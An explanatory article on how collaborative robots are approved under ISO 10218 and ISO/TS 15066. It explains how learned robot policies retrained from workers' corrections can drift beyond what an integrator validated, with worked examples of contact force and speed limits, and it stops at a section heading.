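# Collaborative robot safety standards and policies that keep learning from users

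## How collaborative robots are approved for use beside people

Most industrial robots work behind fences that keep people out while the robots move, because a large arm that welds car bodies can kill a person who steps into its path. Manufacturers now also sell smaller, lighter arms, called "cobots", for jobs where a person works within the robot's reach without a fence. Nobody can rule out contact in these jobs, so the worker's safety depends on limits on force, speed and distance, and on somebody having checked that those limits suit the job.

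Approval usually means that the company that builds the installation assesses the hazards, tests the result against published safety standards and signs for it. In most cases no authority inspects the robot before it starts work. This process relies on someone being able to describe the robot's behaviour beforehand. Some newer robots move under a learned policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings into movement commands, and engineers can keep training that program with data from the people who work beside the robot. The robot may then behave differently from how it did when the company tested it. Whether the approval still holds depends on what it originally covered.

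### An arm, a tray and a fixture

For example, a robot arm on a workbench might take small metal parts from a tray and set them one at a time in a fixture, which holds each part still for the next operation. A worker stands beside the arm, within its reach, and does that operation by hand. Occasionally the arm grips a part crookedly or approaches the fixture from a bad angle, and the worker corrects it by pushing the arm, briefly taking control, or pressing a button that marks the attempt as an error. Each correction becomes training data for the arm's learned policy.

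In machine safety, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a closing gap between gripper and fixture that could catch a finger. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. The machine limits risk through safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately increase it. Examples include a monitored speed limit and a protective stop that halts the arm when a sensor detects a person too close. These functions run on a safety controller, which is hardware and software that engineers validate separately from the program that moves the arm. A Performance Level (PL) grades how reliably a safety function must work, from "a" (lowest) to "e" (highest).

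The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines verification and validation separately in its robotics glossary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). Verification is confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that a thing meets its requirements. Validation is the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of "a specific intended use". An engineer who measures whether a robot arm stops as quickly as its data sheet specifies is verifying it. To validate it, the engineer has to show that the arm stays within the limits for contact with a human body when used with a particular gripper and parts, at a particular bench, with a worker beside it. If the use changes, the verification may well still hold, but the validation no longer applies.

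### Manufacturer, integrator, user

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, which reflect how the industry divides the work. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is for the manufacturer and covers the robot alone, as "an incomplete machine". European law has a similar term, partly completed machinery. A new arm has no gripper, workpiece or job, so nobody can yet work out how it might hurt someone at a particular bench. But the manufacturer can design it soundly, build in safety functions and tell the buyer how well they perform.

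Part 2, published in Britain by the British Standards Institution (BSI) as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is for the integrator, the company that turns the arm into a working installation. In the example, the integrator chooses the gripper, places the tray and the fixture, supplies the program, sets the speed and force limits, and decides where the worker may stand. It then assesses the risks of the whole installation and validates it. In the standard, the user is the entity responsible for using the robot, normally the employer, and the operator is the person at the bench.

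One firm can hold several of these roles. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors, notes that some manufacturers and employers do their own integration. An employer who retrains a learning robot's policy on site is arguably doing part of the integrator's work, perhaps without realizing it.

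Corrections also blur the distinction between operating a robot and programming it. The 2021 vocabulary defines an operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the intended operation, and a task programmer as the person who prepares the task program, the instructions for the job. In the ordinary practice that OSHA describes, a trained programmer switches the robot to manual mode and teaches it the task with a portable control device called a teach pendant. The worker in the example just pushes the robot's arm out of the way and carries on, but if that push becomes training data, the worker has contributed to the next version of the program.

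### How the standards fit together

Machine safety standards form a hierarchy. Type-A standards apply to all machinery. The relevant one here is ISO 12100, which gives the general method for assessing and reducing risk. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines. They include ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which cover the control systems that carry out safety functions. ISO 13849-1 defines the Performance Levels, and IEC 62061 has a parallel scale of Safety Integrity Levels (SIL). Type-C standards cover one kind of machine and include both parts of ISO 10218. If a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines built to it.

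The three layers are used together. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. It reports that Part 1 now has a single sentence on risk assessment, which refers the manufacturer to ISO 12100. The 2011 edition had its own list of matters to consider. For control systems, the robot standard specifies the safety functions and the level each must reach, and the designer uses ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 to build and prove a function of that level.

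The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety-related control function, whereas the new defaults vary by function. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives examples in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*: PL c for the emergency stop, and PL d for both the protective stop and the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. A designer may depart from a default, but doing so requires a fuller risk assessment and more paperwork. Very weak robots, known as Class I, face lighter requirements. According to Hartmann and colleagues, these robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and they usually need only PL b. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II, and Umbreit expects the vast majority to fall into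 that class. The arm in the example is almost certainly Class II, since few factories would buy one that could never move faster than 250 millimetres per second.

A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a law refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract. A European annex in Part 2 describes that part as "one voluntary means" of meeting the essential requirements of EU machinery law, and BSI warns that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations. In Europe, following a listed standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September, gave both 2025 parts this status under the Machinery Directive. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January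 2027, when the Directive's list of standards also lapses.

### From collaborative robot to collaborative application

ISO first published Part 1, which covers the robot, in 2006. In 2011 it published a revised Part 1 and the first edition of Part 2, which extended the standard to integration. The 2011 edition defined "collaborative operation" as a state in which purposely designed robots work with a human, as a comparison by Hartmann and colleagues shows, so they slightly overstate when they write that it did not address collaborative robotics. Designers still lacked a full set of figures for how hard and how fast a robot may touch someone. ISO supplied these in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. The United States adopted it as technical report R15.606.

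The revision that followed took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and ISO published both parts in February 2025. Part 2 now contains most of the 2016 specification, including its contact limits. The new edition also has cybersecurity requirements, which the old one lacked.

For a robot that learns, the removal of the term "collaborative robot" matters more than any of these additions. According to the introduction to both parts, "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." A collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task, which is the portion of the robot's sequence in which the robot application and an operator are within the same safeguarded space. So an arm that works alone for most of its cycle and shares the space only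 at the fixture is still part of a collaborative application.

Examining a robot arm alone does not reveal every hazard, because some depend on how the arm is used. The drafters of Part 2 compare a small payload that can injure, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large one that cannot, such as a box of paper tissues. OSHA likewise warns that a robot able to lift only 3 kilograms can be used in a very dangerous application. Suppose the factory in the running example switches from rounded parts to parts with a sharp edge. The arm, its data sheet and its safety functions stay the same, but a touch that used to leave no mark could now cut the worker's hand.

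In the 2021 vocabulary, the task program was part of the robot system, along with the robot and its gripper. The 2025 edition limits the robot system to hardware and supporting equipment and moves the task program to the robot application, which also includes the workpieces and surrounding machinery. The foreword to Part 2 gives this change as the reason for shifting the emphasis from system to application. The integrator therefore validates a machine in which the program is a part, just as the gripper is.

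### What the approval describes, and what learning changes

This arrangement works well with a conventional program, because the arm follows the same instructions every cycle and the integrator can watch it do so. According to OSHA, the pattern of movement is predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant. Even then, a complex program can contain movements so rare that nobody expects them, and OSHA's manual lists unexpected program changes among the causes of contact injuries. It adds that artificial intelligence lets robot systems change their programming functions in response to what they sense, which can bring further hazards.

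The integrator's risk assessment covers a certain range of movements, speeds, loads, tools and contacts, here called the assessed envelope. An update, meaning any change to the learned policy after the robot has gone into service, may keep the robot's behaviour inside the envelope or take it outside. If the arm learns from corrections to grip each part two millimetres further along, its behaviour changes little and stays inside. But if the worker keeps pushing the arm away from one side of the bench because it blocks their view, the policy may come to prefer a lower route on the other side, where the gripper passes close to the steel edge of the fixture just as the worker reaches for a finished part. The gripper, the parts and the speed limit have not changed, but nobody has measured what happens to a hand caught between the gripper and the edge at that spot, because the arm never went there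 when the integrator took the measurements.

Part 2 covers hazards in intended use and in misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. The worker in this story did not misuse the robot, and it is hard to argue that the integrator should have foreseen a route that the policy learned months later from one person's habits. The approval covers an application with a described task program. After the policy is updated from corrections, it may no longer match that description, and the update alone does not show whether it does.

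How serious this is depends on when the policy changes and on who looks at it first. Three cases need separate treatment.

A frozen policy's parameters do not change during operation, so the policy in use is the same one that was tested. Its movements still vary with the camera image of the tray, so the integrator has to describe and test a range of movements instead of the single path a conventional program would follow. A worker can still push the arm aside, and the arm can yield, but the policy does not learn from the push, so the arm repeats the same mistake on the next cycle.

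In the second case, engineers replace the policy in reviewed batches. They collect corrections over some weeks, train a new version, examine it and release it to the robot. The policy does not change between releases. At each release, engineers can compare the new behaviour with the old description and repeat tests. How many tests they should repeat is still an open question, but a factory that had to repeat all of them every time would soon stop releasing new versions.

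The third robot's policy changes while it works, perhaps after every correction. The version that the integrator tested in the morning may have been replaced by the afternoon, with no release point at which anyone could test the new one. An arm that retrains overnight and starts the next shift without a review is closer to this case than to the second, even though its parameters stay fixed all day. Because testing one version can't show that later versions are safe, any assurance has to come from limits that hold whatever the policy has learned, or from restrictions on what it can learn.

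## How a worker's corrections change a robot's policy

A programmer corrects a conventional robot program by editing it. The program stores waypoints, the positions that the arm passes through in order, so a programmer who wants more room around an obstacle moves the nearest waypoint and saves the file. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) places fixed trajectories of this kind on the lowest of five levels of robot control, with learning starting at the third.

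A learned policy is nearly always a neural network, and the commands it computes, many times a second, depend on the network's parameters. A small research policy has tens of thousands of parameters and a large one has billions. The policy has no waypoints for a worker to move, so corrections change the robot's lasting behaviour by changing these parameters. Training methods differ in what they record from the worker, what they optimise and how soon the new parameters reach the robot.

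### Copying the worker's actions

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. A person demonstrates the task, and engineers record what the robot sensed and what the person did at each moment, then train a network to output the same action for the same input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often performs poorly. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε rather than Tε, because the first mistake takes the robot into a situation missing from the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. For a movement of 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 2.5 mistakes in the worst case instead of 0.05.

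Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot runs the current policy. At some steps the expert's action replaces the policy's, and this happens less often in later rounds.
3. For every situation the robot reached, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
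4. Engineers add these pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. They train the next policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After the last round, Ross and colleagues keep the version of the policy that does best on separate test data. Under the assumptions of the proof, total error grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T². They tried the method on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

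People find the third step awkward. They have to name the right action while somebody or something else is driving, and control may pass back and forth at random. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person decide instead. The person watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and then returns control. In symbols, the combined system in round i follows

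π_i(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is the human's action in situation x, π_N is the policy's action given what its sensors observe (o), and g is 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. Only the moments with g = 1 enter the training data. After each round engineers retrain the policy on everything collected so far, and the new version drives in the next round.

Kelly and colleagues tested this method on a car weaving between parked vehicles, both in simulation and with a real car and simulated obstacles. They began with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, the car's rates of collision and road departure fell faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain cloning. They say the method does not suit tasks in which the person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

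At the workbench, the worker would take over as the gripper nears the fixture from the right, guide it around to the left and let go. The system records the correction as a few seconds of camera images, each paired with a movement command, and training brings the network's commands closer to the worker's. The data don't include the worker's reason for the correction or the many stretches when the worker watched the arm and didn't intervene because nothing looked wrong.

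### Reading a push as a change of objective

A robot that merely yields to a push goes back to its old path once the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot plans its path by maximising a score, θ · Φ(ξ), where ξ is the path, Φ(ξ) is a short list of features totalled along it, such as height above the table or distance from the person, and θ is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts. Engineers choose the features beforehand, and only the weights change.

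When someone pushes the arm, the computer first estimates the path the person had in mind, ξ_H, by spreading the push smoothly along the robot's planned path, ξ_R. It then updates the weights:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where α sets the size of the step. If the intended path scores higher on some feature than the planned one, that feature gains weight. The robot immediately replans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so the change takes effect within the same cycle.

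Suppose the arm in the running example has two features, clearance from the right side of the fixture and height above the bench. The planned path totals 10 for clearance and 20 for height. The worker pushes the arm to the left but accidentally lowers it a little, and the intended path totals 14 for clearance and 17 for height. With α = 0.05, the weight on clearance rises by 0.2 and the weight on height falls by 0.15. The worker wanted only a detour to the left, but the arm has also learned to travel lower.

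*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) develops the same update rule and calls such side effects unintended corrections. Its remedy is to assume that the person meant to change one feature at a time and to update only the weight that best accounts for the push. With the numbers above, that would be the weight on clearance. If the hand had dropped further than it moved sideways, this method would have updated the wrong weight.

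Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. The participants had to keep the cup upright, keep it close to the table and steer it away from a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it only yielded to them. But they did not find the learning arm easier to anticipate, rating it 4.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9 for the arm without learning. One participant said that after a hard push it "would seem to fall into another mode". The ten were young, technically trained people from one university, and the experimenters had shown them the correct movement beforehand, so the study provides little evidence about factory workers with preferences of their own.

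### Rewarding success

A policy that copies a person's commands also copies their hesitations. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy to earn reward, a number that engineers assign to outcomes, and uses human corrections as examples. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a system, HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They first train an image classifier to recognise a finished task, typically with 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the robot earns a reward when the classifier detects success. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the robot practises on its own, and a person with a 3D mouse takes over when it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake.

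The system keeps two stores of data, one for human examples and one for practice. Data from a worker's takeover goes into both, while data from the robot's own movements goes only into the practice store. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so a few minutes of correction count for far more than their share of the running time.

Training adjusts two networks. One, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after action a in situation s. Its training shrinks the squared gap between Q(s, a) and

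r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The other network is the policy, and its training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. The computer sends new parameters to the robot at intervals during practice, so the policy changes while the robot works.

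Luo and colleagues report 100% success on every task they tried, including inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, though a timing belt task took six. Comparison policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%. For nearly all tasks, these policies came from HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. Human corrections seem to have been essential on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same system succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card and none at the dashboard.

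The robots also became faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per cycle against 9.6 for the imitation policies, although nobody had corrected the robots for being slow. This happened because the discount factor, γ, reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 0.99 per step, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start and a success after 100 steps only 0.37, so training favours finishing sooner. Shorter cycles are useful in a factory, but integrators make assumptions about a robot's speed when they assess its risks.

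The way people correct a robot also affects what it learns. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that carry the task to success, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates the value of the situations leading up to them and training can become unstable. But a worker with a quota to meet would naturally grab the arm and finish the job. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on a UR5e, an arm widely sold for work beside people. Each of its five tasks starts with 20 demonstrations, followed by live corrections.

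### Large models and fleets

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies a related idea to a much larger network. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. In each round of the training method, RECAP, robots attempt the task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert takes over some attempts by remote control to fix mistakes. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The engineers compare its predictions before and after an action to calculate the action's advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected.

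Amin and colleagues label actions "Advantage: positive" if their computed advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise, then train the policy on all of them with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive label. Actions a person takes while controlling the robot are also labeled positive, regardless of their computed advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable assuming experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality.

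The most factory-like test was folding, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes. Each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with human takeovers. Throughput, the number of boxes finished per hour, fell after the first round, so releasing that version would have slowed the line. After the second round, throughput was about twice its starting level. Folding and labelling each succeeded about 90% of the time within the ten-minute limit. In another test, two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, mostly stopped the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. The final policy succeeded 97% of the time.

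RECAP retrains in batches, and every round starts from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same method to humanoid robots in shops, keeping both the restart each round and the automatic approval of human corrections.

Other work in 2026 shortens the interval between experience and update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to making tea. The robots sent their attempts, including occasional human takeovers, to one computer, which trained a shared policy and periodically sent back the new version. After a few hours, the policy succeeded in 95% of attempts on average. Adding robots also sped up learning in *SOP* (2026), where the success rate after 180 minutes was 80.5%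 with one robot and 92.5% with four. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools the attempts of 96 robots and needs no corrective actions from people, only a record of whether each attempt succeeded.

When robots share a policy, one worker's corrections can change how another worker's robot moves. An arm may start the week approaching a fixture differently because a worker in another plant, whose bench is laid out the other way round, repeatedly corrected a similar arm by pushing it.

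### Why a small correction can have distant effects

Moving a taught waypoint changes the path just before and after it, along with any movement the programmer defined relative to it. The rest of the program stays the same. The arm may also reach the new position with its elbow on the other side. Any unexpected movement will repeat on every cycle, so one slow test run will usually reveal it.

In a neural network the same parameters help to produce the command in every situation. Write f(s) for the command in situation s, and suppose that in situation c the worker's command differs from the policy's by an amount e. One training step changes each parameter in proportion to e and to the parameter's influence on f(c). To a first approximation, the command in any other situation s then changes by

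η · e · (∇f(s) · ∇f(c))

where η is the step size and ∇f lists how strongly each parameter influences the command. The change at s is zero only if the two lists are perpendicular, and nothing about training makes them so.

Correcting a robot in one situation can also change what it does in others, even if its policy has only two parameters. Suppose the sideways command is w·x + b, where x is the row of the tray the part came from, and the worker corrects a part from row 1 by one centimetre. A training step with step size 0.1 raises w and b by 0.1 each. This changes the command by 0.2 centimetres for row 1 and by 0.4 centimetres for row 3, which nobody corrected.

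People use learning because corrections spread this way. A worker who corrects the arm on row 1 would not want to repeat the correction on rows 2 and 3. The method of Bajcsy and colleagues also spreads corrections, so a push away from one obstacle makes the arm plan a wider path around the next one before reaching it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* notes that with a different mathematical measure of distance between paths, the push would have moved only the point the person touched, much as a programmer moves a waypoint. An engineer can read off what a push has changed when the policy has a handful of named weights. If the policy is a network with several billion parameters, the engineer can compute the new command for any particular camera image, but not for every image the robot will ever see.

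### Mistaken and conflicting corrections

Most of these methods assume that the person's corrections are right, but workers get tired, misjudge distances and disagree with one another, and the arm's momentum distorts their pushes. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) finds that training a policy to match each imperfect correction exactly can steer it away from the behaviour the person wanted, particularly with very flexible networks. The paper instead treats a correction as indicating a set of acceptable actions. In simulation and on real robots, this method worked much better with noisy or partial corrections and remained competitive when the corrections were accurate.

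Conflicting corrections can do more damage than noisy ones. A simple network trained to minimise squared error on two conflicting commands will settle near their average. If the day shift leads the gripper round the left of a clamp and the night shift leads it round the right, the averaged path runs into the clamp. Models that represent several distinct movements can avoid this, but the robot may use either route on a given cycle.

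In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied what happens when several people correct one robot in turn. They used simulation and scripted users, which let them rerun the sessions with one user left out. In one of their two tasks, a three-jointed arm lifts an object over a block and places it on a shelf. The users disagree about whether the elbow should point up or down, where on the shelf the object belongs and how fast the joints may turn. Three users each had four sessions of ten attempts. After every session, the policy trained for 200 steps on data drawn half from that session's corrections, a quarter from all earlier corrections and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

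Pathak and Krishna got a measurably different policy when they trained on the same sessions in shuffled order. A list of corrections therefore does not determine a policy. To reproduce last month's version, a factory also needs the order of the sessions, the random seeds and the training settings.

They also compared full takeovers with nudges, in which the recorded action blends the user's choice with the robot's:

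a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user

Here, α is the strength of the nudge. At α = 0.3, 70% of each correction is the robot's own action, including whatever earlier users had taught it. When all users had corrected the robot by taking over, an ordered log of the training was enough to rebuild the policy without a user who withdrew, but none of the methods tested could do this after nudges of moderate strength. A worker pushing on a moving arm is probably closer to nudging it than to taking over, unless the arm goes slack when touched.

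Bad habits also persisted. In a simpler delivery task, one user had taught the robot a route that all the others opposed. Further training with only the others reduced the habit to 15% of its original strength, where it stayed because the stored corrections kept reinforcing it. Deleting them brought it down to 2%. The log could be used to identify one clearly harmful user among three in 85 to 95% of runs. With six users of varied preferences, ranking their influence from the log was no more accurate than counting their corrections. Scripted users are far more consistent than people, so a real factory's log would probably be harder to interpret.

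### Forgetting

Training on new data can also erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in simulation. A vision-language-action model that had learned ten tasks succeeded at them 90.8% of the time. After further training on expert demonstrations of new tasks, it succeeded 93% of the time on the new tasks and 16.6% on the old ones. Its success rate on six of the old tasks fell to zero. Training on full demonstrations of different tasks is a heavier intervention than correcting one movement at one bench, so these figures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what a typical update will do.

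The usual protection against forgetting is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the same experiments, the model generated its own examples of the old tasks for rehearsal, which reduced forgetting. HIL-SERL and the simulated robots of Pathak and Krishna use rehearsal by default because every batch includes earlier data. However, rehearsal protects only what the old data contain, and it also preserves any bad habits in the stored corrections.

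The choice of training algorithm may also help a robot keep its old abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that models forget less when they learn through practice with reinforcement learning than when they train on fixed examples, and that forgetting increases as a model's outputs move further from the original model's. This is weak evidence for factory arms, because three of the four tests used language models and the fourth used a simulated robot.

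*FlowCorrect* (2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a small correction module that switches on only in situations like those where the robot failed. Of the designs described here, this is the closest to moving a single waypoint, but it still depends on the module switching on in the right situations.

Most of these studies report success rates, which don't measure much of what concerns a person standing next to the arm. A policy can keep all its old skills and deliver every part to the fixture, but still move the arm along a different route and at a different speed than before.

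### Teaching the arm to come from the left

Suppose the worker in the running example corrects the arm forty times over two weeks, always moving it to approach the fixture from the left. What the arm learns depends on the method. With imitation learning, the arm copies the worker's movements, including their slowness, when its camera images resemble those from the corrections. With a method that infers objectives, the arm gives more weight to clearance from the right side and may then keep clear of that side on every trip. With reinforcement learning, the arm keeps approaching from the left only as long as doing so leads to success quickly, and further practice may tighten the worker's wide curve until the gripper just clears the fixture.

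The arm also does not have to reproduce the movement it was shown. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's grip and hand differed from the person's, so it succeeded with a quite different hand motion. The paper concludes that a safety assessment of the demonstrated movement may not hold for the learned one.

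The table sets out what could plausibly change at the bench.

| What may change | At the fixture, where the worker corrected it | Elsewhere, where nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The gripper swings out to the left and, if the worker's hand dipped, travels lower | Parts from the far end of the tray also take the left route, across the worker's side of the bench |
| Speed profile | The arm copies the worker's slow approach, or speeds up to make good the longer route | The arm moves faster on the empty trip back to the tray |
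| Grasp | The gripper holds the part at an angle that suits an approach from the left | A part lying crooked in the tray ends up with one corner sticking out of the gripper |
| Arm posture | The elbow swings outward to bring the gripper in from the left | The elbow stays out while the arm waits above the tray |
| Contact points | A hand at the fixture would meet the edge of the part instead of the rounded gripper housing | The elbow passes close to a shelf post that it never used to approach |

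The worker asked only for the first half of the first entry, but any of the other changes could come with it and alter which hazards the application presents. Some would be obvious within minutes, while others depend on conditions that the corrections never covered. For example, if the worker made all forty corrections with the tray at least half full, the camera's image of a nearly empty tray would be unlike any recorded during those corrections. The arm might then come from the left as taught, from the right as before, or along a path between the two that passes over the top of the fixture, where the worker's hands are.

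## What the force, speed and distance limits guarantee when the policy changes

The safety controller enforces the limits on force, speed and distance that the integrator set beforehand, whatever the policy commands. They still apply if, for example, the arm learns to approach the fixture from the left. But the integrator calculated those limits from facts about the application, such as the shape of the surface that would strike a hand, and a policy update can change those facts without changing the limits.

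Umbreit, writing for IBF Solutions, lists the three methods in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 for letting people share space with a moving robot. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, so that they cannot touch while the robot is still moving dangerously. In hand-guided control, the person leads the arm. An application can combine the methods. In the running example, the worker and the arm reach into the same fixture, so the integrator would probably rely mainly on power and force limiting.

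### Limits for each part of the body

The standard gives limits for 29 places on the body, some as a force in newtons and some as a pressure, which is force divided by the contact area. Umbreit explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while the force limits matter most for broad surfaces like the robot's arm or a padded cover.

The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something solid and keeps pressing. In a transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these rules to ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that Part 2 absorbed. That specification treats contacts shorter than half a second as transient and doubles the limits for them, because tissue tolerates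 a brief load better than a lasting one. The limits for the skull, forehead and face are not raised. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits as 280 newtons in the first half-second and 140 newtons after that, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

Force arises only once the robot touches someone, so the integrator needs to know how fast the arm may move beforehand. The specification answers this with a simple model in which the robot and the hand are two masses and the hand's soft tissue is a spring between them:

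1. The robot, with effective mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a resting hand of effective mass m_H.
2. The tissue compresses until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v · m_R / (m_R + m_H).
3. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
4. The compressed tissue holds this energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
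5. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

For the hand, the specification sets m_H at 0.6 kilograms and k at 75 newtons per millimetre. It estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. If the arm in the example has 22 kilograms of moving parts and carries a gripper and part weighing 1 kilogram, m_R is 12 kilograms and μ is 0.57 kilograms. With a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at about 1.35 metres per second relative to the hand. If the worker reaches towards the gripper at 0.5 metres per second, the arm's own speed must therefore stay below about 0.85 metres per second.

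The hand is so light that it gets knocked aside, so the robot's mass makes almost no difference. An arm with twice the effective mass could still move at 1.34 metres per second.

### Where the pain limits came from

The limits mark the onset of pain. The specification's pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers slowly pressed a metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body until it began to hurt. The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from the literature, to be replaced when better data exist.

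To supply those data, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. They used a hand-cranked probe to imitate pinching and a pendulum to imitate impacts, and raised the load until the person reported slight pain. For a blunt contact with the back of the hand, they propose limits of 150 newtons for pinching and 250 for impact. The specification's limits are therefore slightly stricter than theirs for pinching and more lenient for impact. Using 250 newtons in the formula lowers the arm's permitted speed from 1.35 to 1.21 metres per second. Their results also show that doubling the limits for brief contacts is only a rough rule. For blunt contacts, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in a pinch, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the part of the body.

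The pressure data are in sharper dispute. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 people and the same kind of probe, and mostly found much lower thresholds. At the abdomen, their 90th percentile was 49 newtons per square centimetre, against 335 in the Mainz data. They argue that the Mainz figure cannot be right, because a pressure of 335 on soft tissue would take roughly 335 newtons of force, while the Mainz group reported a force threshold of 36. Their values agree better with those that Park, Han and colleagues (2019) reported in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* after testing 90 Korean men at 15 sites. At the back of the hand, the site used in the example, the Behrens and Mainz values differ little (238 against 279). They differ much more at the forearm (83 against 251), so the limits are much less certain when the robot's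 elbow or gripper catches the worker there.

Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed a probe against 40 men at 29 places on the body and measured the most pain they could bear as well as its onset. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports impact tests, which are scarcer, but only for two places on the body. These studies have not yet changed the limits, which, according to Zanella and colleagues, passed unchanged from the specification into Annex M of Part 2. Hartmann and colleagues add that the annex is formally only informative, though the main text refers integrators to it.

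The pressure limits for pinching are set at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds among the people tested, so a contact exactly at the limit would cause at least slight pain to about three people in four. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling from blunt contact begins at about three times the load that first causes pain. An arm that slightly exceeds a blunt-contact limit is therefore more likely to cause the worker pain than injury, but this margin does not apply to sharp edges.

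### An update that turns an edge forward

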